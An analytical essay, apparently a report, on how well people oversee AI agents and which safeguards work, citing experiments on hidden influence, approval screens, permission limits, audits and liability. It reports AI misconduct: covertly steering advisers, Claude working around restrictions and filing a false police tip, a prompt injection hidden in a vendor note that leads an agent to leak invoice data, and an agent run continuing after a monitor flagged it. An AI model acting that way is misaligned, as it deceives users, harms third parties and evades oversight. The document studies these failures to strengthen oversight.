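This doesn't establish that the other 85 per cent were unaware of the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and a good argument for measuring yield per hectare is no worse because someone else thought of it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. Either way, a manager who read the explanations would conclude that an expert had weighed the options, when a coin flip had settled most of the decisions. A reviewer looking for errors would not discover this either, because both options were defensible.

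The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). If the agent's preference made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Its indirect influence may have been greater. Knowing only which way the agent leaned on the four earlier decisions, the researchers could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 per cent. An example shows how such influence could work. The co-operative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. Suppose the service raises yields per hectare by 5 per cent and costs per hectare by 3 per cent.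 Measured per hectare, the gain exceeds the board's target. Measured per unit of cost, it is 1.05 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or about 1.9 per cent, which falls short. If the agent chose to measure by cost, the analyst would herself recommend ending the service, and by that measure she would be right.

The trial has several weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from seeing the data and then choosing whichever analysis looks best. Late registration could hardly have created an effect as large as the one on the analytical decisions, but it is another reason for caution about the recommendation. The trial also used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience.

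More importantly, this agent had instructions to argue for one side, unlike ordinary agents. They do have preferences, though. With no assigned leaning, the agent picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. But the trial doesn't measure how hard an agent pushes those preferences without being told to.

Using the agent also had clear benefits. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news story ("AI quietly leads experts astray"), reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. People chose whether to use an agent and were not assigned by the coin flips, so part of the difference may be due to the people. Even if half of the difference is due to the agent, many organisations would accept its preference between two sound methods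 in return for far fewer broken analyses, but they should know that they are making this trade.

### Influence that people underrate

Shoppers also underrate the influence of AI. Amazon displays AI-written summaries of customer reviews, and *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect on 278 people. Participants rated four products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags) on a five-point scale, first after reading the seller's description, then after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and again after seeing the other. The researchers had rewritten each summary into a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

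On average, a summary moved people's opinion of a product by 0.64 of a point in the summary's direction. According to the researchers' model, the shift was about 0.9 of a point when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

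Participants sided more with the reviews when the summary and the reviews conflicted, so the study does not show people helplessly following AI. But whoever designs the page decides which of the two a shopper reads first, and a shopper who considers the summaries unimportant has no reason to question the order.

This makes it harder for users to detect an adviser that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, with an AI adviser. Some advisers secretly promoted a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87 per cent of the people advised by the simpler of the two misaligned advisers called it helpful, compared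 with 97.5 per cent for a neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were almost the same, at 86.5 and 87.2 per cent. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would struggle to tell a misaligned adviser from a neutral one.

People may also stop noticing that they could decline to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Hardly anyone declined when advice was available, even if it appeared on the screen unrequested. Participants with advice were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalising mistakes helped, but they still declined much less often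 than people without advice. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments exaggerate how much a normal AI system would harm accuracy. The drop in "I don't know" answers is the more general finding, and it matters for reviewers, who often ought to say that a file does not contain enough to confirm a refusal.

### When nobody tells the person affected

In all these studies, the person at least knew that an AI was involved, but the babysitter whom a parent's agent confused with someone else doesn't. She never applied, so she gets no refusal, and she can't tell the agent's mistake from a quiet week. The parent sees a list of good candidates and has no reason to ask who is missing. Each has half the information needed to correct the error, and neither has a reason to contact the other.

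In *DelegationBench*, most models went ahead with an action about as often when other people would see the result as when they wouldn't. The test used twelve pairs of scenarios that differed only in this respect. The largest reduction for any model was about 17 percentage points, whereas making an action irreversible reduced the rate by up to 63. This is only a little evidence about how agents treat other people, because Pochampally built the pairs from three types of situation, and an action that others can see doesn't necessarily harm them. But these models did not reliably check before involving outsiders, so users may be wrong to assume that an agent will.

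In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions that Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

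The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. That outcome owed more to luck than to the three safeguards. Anthropic could not retract a tip it had not detected, and the police could not ask for an explanation of something they had not heard about. Once the company knew, it intervened by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic built the model and studies such behaviour. A small firm whose agent sent a false report to a supplier or a regulator might take much longer than two months to find out, if it ever did.

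### Losses that show only in aggregate

A decision can cause harm that nobody notices, even when everyone involved has read it and is content with it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) deliberately created this situation. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them in a market where the agents closed deals without consulting anyone. The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller, weaker model. The employees didn't know about this difference.

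For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

The employees rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

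Nobody lost money, because the sales that went ahead came from a market that used only Opus. This was a small pilot among volunteers who work for an AI company, but it isolates the problem well. The owner of the bicycle could have read every message and received a faithful explanation, that the buyer offered $38 and the agent accepted, without learning of the $65. Only someone who could compare many deals, or run the same one twice, would know that she had done badly. In an ordinary market, that would most likely be the company providing the agents, which may not want to advertise the difference.

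### Unseen choices by staff and advisers

Managers depend on choices they never see. A finance director doesn't know which exchange rate a clerk used, and an assistant who narrows a list of ninety hotels to three influences the trip as much as an AI agent would. Organisations have worked this way for centuries, so it is fair to ask why an AI agent should need special treatment.

There is good evidence that people influence experts' decisions in this way without the experts noticing. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

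Researchers' beliefs also influence their results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' prior views on immigration affected their estimates through technical choices, such as which countries and survey years to include. The paper also reports that two AI coding agents' estimates barely changed when the agents were told to hold an anti-immigration view. On this evidence, an agent could be a less partisan research assistant than a person.

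The Anthropic trial doesn't settle the objection, because nobody in it worked with a human colleague who argued for one side. The analysts might have followed a persuasive colleague just as often. Following the agent may not even have been a mistake. Collins makes this point in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* about an experiment that led workers to believe an AI was 85 per cent accurate, then had them use it on a test in which it was right 58 per cent of the time. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for trusting information designed to deceive them. The analysts likewise had no reason to suspect a coin flip, and the agent's arguments were honest. *DelegationBench* has a similar gap, because its human participants judged proposed actions but didn't do the tasks. We therefore don't know whether people also ask less often while working than they say they would.

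So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks an unseen choice is unacceptable in itself, but it works less well against the worry that the same choice will be made everywhere. Human advisers lean in different directions. When one research team includes all countries and another leaves some out, their results clash and somebody asks why. An agent that picks the same five options in 91 per cent of runs brings the same leanings to every team that uses it. According to 凤凰网, the researchers who ran the Anthropic trial warn that this could create a false consensus and make reviews of AI safety less independent.

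The trial's figures give an idea of how much less useful a second opinion could become when both analysts use AI agents. Suppose two analysts each choose independently between two equally defensible methods. They will disagree half the time, and the disagreement alerts their client that there was a choice to make. Now suppose both use agents that favour the same method, and each analyst adopts it 86 per cent of the time. They will disagree only when exactly one of them uses the other method, which happens in about 24 per cent of cases (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Over four such decisions, the chance that they agree on everything rises from about 6 per cent to 33 per cent. In those cases, the client receives two matching reports, with nothing in either to suggest that the methods were open to question.

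## Can better design make the three safeguards work?

Most of the safeguards that failed in earlier cases were crude. Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, and users of AI agents often get a log too long to read or a prompt that shows only the next step. The failures may therefore be due more to bad design than to the limits of what people can do. In the maze experiments, people relied less on wrong advice when it was easy to check, and the hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores because they had other evidence and the authority to use it.

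Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as work that an organisation has to plan, staff and divide among several groups, so that no single reviewer has to catch everything. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI-written report, a system designer might watch for falling accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system. Mitchell and colleagues add that AI companies tell users to double-check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so.

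If this is right, a better design should help people catch more errors. Several experiments have tested this, and most also recorded how much time or effort the new design required, which people hope to save by delegating.

### Showing users the choices an agent made

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should finish its task and then show the user which other choices it could have made. In their example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that every child lives in the state and finds the correct price for residents. The teacher checks the price against the website, sees nothing wrong, and has to pay a surcharge at the door.

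The team, mostly at the University of Washington, tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Each considered two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For one question, they saw a single analysis described as the work of an AI agent. For the other, they saw three or nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results ranging from positive to negative. The single analysis always had an extreme result.

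The researchers measured deference by how far a result moved people's beliefs:

weight of advice = (belief after − belief before) / (result shown − belief before)

Someone who expects an effect of 0, sees a result of 10 and then estimates 7 has given the result a weight of 0.7. When people saw the alternatives, the weight they gave extreme results was 0.28 lower on average. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the analyses and found the task more mentally demanding. Few would have thought of the alternatives unaided. When the researchers asked people what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or statistical model.

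This is good evidence that a display can reduce deference, but the size of the effect depends on the set-up. An agent that picked a typical method would mislead people less, so showing them the alternatives would change less. The alternatives were also chosen by human experts, and an agent that has to list its own might leave out the one that matters, such as the price for children from another state.

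In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built Sidecar, a panel beside an agent's chat that shows users the agent's choices while it is still working. A second AI model reads the agent's work and lists choices that the user's instructions did not settle, such as the formula for how many dishes a shared dinner needs. For the expense agent, an entry might read "converted yen at last month's rate".

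Sixteen employees of a large technology company built small web programs or made short videos, once with the Sidecar panel and once without it. Six of them noticed unwanted choices while the agent was still running and could step in before it finished. Participants spent 13 per cent of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35 per cent without it. The waits were about equally long, so people mostly used the panel during time they would have spent waiting anyway. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 without Sidecar to 5.0 with it, on a seven-point scale.

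Pu and colleagues measured attention and engagement, but not whether people deferred less to the agent or produced better work. Five participants said novelty was part of the appeal. The panel also listed choices that some users didn't want to make. A designer with no coding background saw entries about an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and font. Any choice the second model misses stays as hidden as before, and many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code.

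A display can also encourage deference. *Atlas* (2026) reports that researchers who used agents delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question. One researcher, whose agent sometimes set out its options with reasons, followed its top recommendation 80 per cent of the time, though those recommendations may have been good. The Washington display did not mark any analysis as recommended by the agent, and two participants asked for it to do so. Adding this feature could bring back some of the deference that the display had removed.

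### Approval screens that show consequences

An approval prompt can mislead even a careful reader, because a series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send email, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's instructions only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

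Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that shows the user's original instruction word for word, along with the combined effect of the agent's steps. Here it would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this. The researchers compared this screen with three others in a test with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each used one screen to make 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

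| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

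Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and the benefit of organising them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence screen than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with each display. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files on its way out.

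The rarer unsafe requests are, the more time and wrongly refused requests it takes to stop each one. Suppose the finance manager receives 400 requests a day and four are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, replacing the short prompt with the consequence screen would stop about 1.2 more unsafe requests a day, but it would take nearly two more hours and lead the manager to refuse about 23 more harmless requests. That is worthwhile if an unsafe request could expose the company's payroll, but not if it could only waste €4. The real gain would probably be smaller, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and someone who sees one unsafe request in a hundred is likely to read less carefully.

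The screen also depends on the accuracy of the monitoring software behind it. In a separate test, that software raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations. It reported insufficient evidence for six others and missed the remaining seven, so users would get no warning of those seven. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when the statement on the screen is wrong. There is reason to worry that they won't, because *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in the usual long list of an agent's actions. According to Hossain and colleagues, the same research found that a design that helped people find errors faster also gave them false confidence.

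### Rules that users write in advance

Asking people less often is another way to save their attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves, and others left the review to an AI model. A third group wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

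The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. In this group, a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Writing the rules also took time, and the group did not reliably save time overall.

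The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. People may have chosen "ask" because they didn't want to forbid a payment they hadn't yet seen, and "ask" felt like the careful answer. But a rule saves attention only if the user chooses "allow" or "never".

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach makes people think before the AI can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either made a decision first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see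 it.

These obstacles significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The obstacles helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, and a company can't count on all its reviewers enjoying it.

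A 30-second wait before each of 400 expense claims would add three hours and 20 minutes to the manager's day. Deciding first would take even longer, because the manager would have to do the whole job by hand, judging every claim before seeing the agent's verdict. Deciding first suits a few important recommendations, such as a diagnosis or a loan. It hardly applies when an agent books a flight, because the user sees finished work instead of advice. It also gives limited protection, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial often gave up a position they had already taken when the agent disagreed.

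Many AI assistants now ask the user questions before they answer. This should reduce the number of decisions they make without asking. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after the user answers such questions. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. Everyone received three replies, two of which broke one of the requirements.

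| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also accepted more replies, both sound and flawed, much as people do when an AI explains its answers. They named the error in 30 per cent of flawed replies, compared with 38 per cent among people who had not answered questions, but that difference could be due to chance.

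Errors related to the assistant's questions were the hardest to catch. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock herself, then recommend one that suited her answer but would take two weeks to arrive, when she needed it within one. Among people who had answered questions, 60 per cent accepted a reply with a related error, compared with 43 per cent when the error concerned something the assistant had not asked about. An assistant that gets her preference right may seem to have handled the whole subject. Showing her firm requirements next to the answer may not be enough to prevent this, because participants already had them listed on screen beside the chat.

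### Friction, rotation and training

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but they also want changes to the work itself, because no interface can help a reviewer who is exhausted by too long a shift or has forgotten how to do the job. Here is how some of their proposals might apply to the expense agent.

| Proposal | What the company would do | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
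| Deliberate friction | Make the manager write down what assumption an approval rests on | People may type anything to get past the box |
| Planted errors | Slip known mistakes into the queue and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training | Reviewers spend time on false cases |
| Rotation and breaks | Move reviewers between checking the agent and other tasks | The company needs more trained staff |
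| Practice without AI | Have reviewers process some claims by hand | The company gives up part of the saving |
| Separate roles | Keep approval away from anyone who benefits from it | The owner of a personal agent has nobody else to ask |

Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from research on attention and automation but do not test them on people who supervise agents. They also describe two forms of monitoring that they present as new, though both are still only ideas. One would track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as the reviewer tires. They warn that any such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer judged on time per claim can leave the page open and look at something else.

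Planted errors look the most useful of these proposals, because a company could use them to measure what share of mistakes its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from falling review times and rising approval rates. But the estimate would be rough at first. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. The company also can't plant kinds of mistake it hasn't thought of.

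### Stating what would reverse a decision

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that an agent record what would have changed each consequential choice it makes in a delegated task, along with the options, the choice, the reason for it and how confident the agent was. The expense agent might record that it considered the card company's exchange rate and the central bank's, chose the card company's because the travel policy names neither, and would switch if the policy named the central bank's.

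This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but Lumbroso adds a way to test it. Someone who took no part in the task reads only the record and predicts what the agent would do if the policy did name the central bank's rate. The tester then runs the agent with the original policy and again with the changed one. If the agent uses the card company's rate both times, the condition in the record may not have affected its choice. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the hotel's name, and check that the choice stays the same.

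Lumbroso's evidence comes from projects he worked on, and he says the examples are illustrations. In one, a written record for a piece of software included a recommendation to turn an option off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off since 2022, so the recommendation was withdrawn. The written reason gave the collaborator something to check, but the example can't show that the mistake would have gone unnoticed without it.

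Lumbroso also warns that the record will become a formality if agents fill in the fields and nobody checks them. Passing the test shows that a record predicts the agent's choices, but the facts it states could still be false. Each test requires running the agent again, so he suggests testing only a sample. Someone has to decide which choices are consequential enough to record. If the agent decides, it could leave out the exchange rate.

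### The incentive to leave these remedies out

Companies sell agents as a way to save effort, and most of these remedies require people to put some of that effort back in. The added effort matters more for small tasks. In the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's trial, the median analysis took 25 minutes less with an agent. Spending another 138 seconds looking at alternative methods would use up about 9 per cent of that saving, but about three-quarters of the saving on an expense claim that takes three minutes to check by hand. The incentive to skip the remedy is therefore strongest for small, frequent decisions, which are also the ones where reviewers most easily fall into a routine.

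User satisfaction can be a poor guide to which remedies to keep. A company that went by its ratings would keep the clarifying questions, even though people checked less after them, and drop the requirement to decide first, even though it reduced overreliance. But people don't dislike every remedy. Two-thirds of participants in the Washington study preferred the display with alternatives, and some users of Sidecar said it made waiting more fun. One researcher in *Atlas* became less willing to give his agent long tasks after its hidden decisions caused him trouble, so a developer that wants people to delegate more has some commercial reason to make decisions visible.

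Developers have also responded to approval fatigue by making their tools ask for approval less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in Claude Code partly for this reason. The practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so their approvals may not be a sign of trust. Removing prompts that nobody reads may still be sensible, since the AI reviewer in Yan's experiment blocked only about six percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action themselves.

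Mitchell and colleagues want employers to replace volume targets with rewards for careful review. An employer has good reason to do this when it pays for the mistakes, as with duplicate payments. It has much less reason when the loss falls on an employee who never notices a poor exchange rate, or on a tenant who never learns why they were rejected.

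## Which safeguards do not depend on someone noticing an error?

Better screens and shorter shifts help only if a person looks at the right decision. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed other measures that prevent errors, find them in bulk or make someone liable for them. Each makes up for a failure at a different one of the five steps from a wrong decision to a corrected one.

### Limits set in advance

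A limit on what an agent can do works whether or not anyone is watching. It makes up for failures at the last step, acting in time, because it prevents the harmful action. Suppose the expense agent starts making duplicate payments of €200, one every three seconds. If it pays from an account that holds €10,000, the money runs out after two and a half minutes, even if the manager is asleep. With access to the company's main account, the agent could pay out €1.92 million in an eight-hour night.

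*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for a digital identity industry group, separates what a system can do from what it has the right to do. A clerk with a key to the safe knows that he may not empty it, but software has no such understanding, so its designers must build the difference in. Bucci and Lu recommend giving an agent the least authority its task requires, for a limited time, and making that authority easy to withdraw. If the software can't confirm that an action is authorised, for instance during a network outage, it should refuse.

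Narrow permissions also block useful work. In the first run of Anthropic's vending-machine experiment, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A till that rejected any price below cost would have prevented both. To prevent the later order of live fish, someone would have needed to anticipate it or restrict Claude to a list of approved products. Such a list might also have excluded the speciality drinks that Claude correctly inferred employees wanted.

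Bucci and Lu see a related difficulty with agents built on language models. Because these agents work out how to do a task as they go, nobody can fully predict which permissions they will need. A permission may also leave out its purpose, so an agent with permission to email the auditor can send the wrong file.

Companies can also restrict agents to actions that someone can undo, such as booking refundable tickets. If a wrong booking wastes a €300 ticket and a refundable ticket costs €40 more, the surcharge saves money only when the agent gets more than about 13 per cent of bookings wrong. Unlike a spending cap, this limit still relies on the traveller to notice the mistake, but it gives her more time.

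### Decisions reserved for people

Some decisions are too serious to leave to an agent, whatever its spending limit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses how AI developers are delegating their own research to agents. It argues that developers should disclose which decisions only a person may authorise. It suggests reserving decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

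Reserving a decision for a person ensures that someone knows about it before the agent proceeds. It also avoids the delay between noticing a problem and stopping it. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

When decisions are reserved for people, the AI has to wait for them. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time idle, waiting for a person to respond. A developer racing its competitors will want to keep the list of reserved decisions short. A short list also helps with oversight, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve.

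A person can also approve a reserved decision without thinking about it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and reporting how many the responsible people reject. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know alongside patients' samples.

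This resembles the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues suggest for ordinary reviewers, but here governments would see the results. Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They expect such tests to make reviewers look better than they are, because people take more care when they suspect a test. Serious decisions are also rare, so a company that makes ten a year would double its senior staff's workload by planting even ten flawed ones.

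### Proof before use

Public bodies often adopt an algorithm on the assumption that the people using it will correct its mistakes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. Judges have no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, somebody should first find out whether judges use it well.

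Green would require the agency to justify the algorithm in two stages. The agency would first write a report on whether it should use the algorithm for the decision at all. Green would prohibit some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software became. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much the decision calls for individual judgment and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, transparent tests.

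| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is less trustworthy** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **Algorithm is more trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm involved where research shows a benefit |

The agency must also show that people and the algorithm can work together, if it plans for them to do so. Its developers would run quick experiments with members of the public to find where the collaboration fails, then test the people who will do the job. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring those people afterwards, because judges' use of algorithms has changed over time. In the second stage, the agency would show the report to the public and need its approval through a participatory review.

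Under this proposal, an agency could no longer assume that reviewers will manage the third step, judging that a decision is wrong. Testing would take months, during which people would go without a tool that might have helped them. A laboratory test may also overstate how well reviewers will perform when they later have 400 cases to clear in a morning. And a family that delegates its travel bookings can't run experiments on itself, so for personal agents the provider would have to do the testing.

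### Audits of outcomes

An audit of many decisions can find an error that cannot be seen in any one of them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The software scored patients by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Black patients typically cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so they received lower scores. At the score where the software automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

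A faithful explanation of one patient's low score would have been that the software predicted low treatment costs for her, which would not have revealed this. The researchers found it because they had the scores and later medical records of almost 50,000 people.

The researchers took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A revised version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the disparity by 84 per cent, but it did not help patients who had already missed out. The study reported the revision as an experiment and did not establish how many hospitals went on to use it.

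Auditors need larger samples to detect smaller disparities. If a lender refuses 30 per cent of renters and 20 per cent of otherwise similar homeowners, an auditor needs about 290 applications from each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. If the rates are 30 and 28 per cent, the auditor needs about 8,000 from each group for the same chance. An audit can therefore replace the need for someone to notice and judge an error at a big bank, but a small landlord's office rarely has enough applications for this.

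### Liability

Liability gives the finance manager a reason to consider other people's losses when deciding whether a refusal is worth checking. It works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the error at the lowest cost, which may be the company that built the system rather than the person reviewing its output.

Suppose a background-check company sells a million reports a year and one in a thousand mixes up two people, costing each victim €2,000. A better matching process would cost €500,000 a year and prevent 80 per cent of these errors, saving the victims €1.6 million. If the company must compensate every victim, it will buy the process without waiting for anyone to complain, but if it owes them nothing, it has no financial reason to do so.

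But if only one victim in ten discovers the error and claims, the better process saves the company just €160,000 in compensation and is no longer worth buying. For it to be worth buying, at least 31 per cent of victims would have to claim successfully. Liability thus removes the need to notice an error in time to stop it, but enough people still have to notice it afterwards. Fines or higher damages can make up for missing claims if a court or regulator knows roughly how many victims did not claim.

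China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院), published an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Under Article 3, someone who causes harm with AI is liable only if at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. To decide fault, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, the risks it posed, what its developer and provider did or could technically have done to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control it.

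The article does not state whether greater autonomy should help or hurt a given defendant. But if an agent chose an exchange rate without being asked, the factors let its user reasonably argue that she could not have controlled the choice. The provider can reply that it could not have foreseen every company's travel policy. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility for an agent is spread over so many parties that the provider's disclosure alone doesn't resolve the problem.

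Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion guides judges in applying existing law and does not create new law. Under the fault rule, the injured person generally has to prove that the defendant did something wrong. The court chose this rule because it feared that heavier liability would discourage innovation while the industry is young. Physical products such as self-driving cars come under product liability instead. Judges deciding whether such a product was defective should consider factors such as its capacity to learn and how much control the user had, according to 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026).

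The court also wanted to change what companies do before anyone is hurt. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the courts' newspaper, 人民法院报, reports that the court's adjudication committee wanted to restrain developers' and providers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

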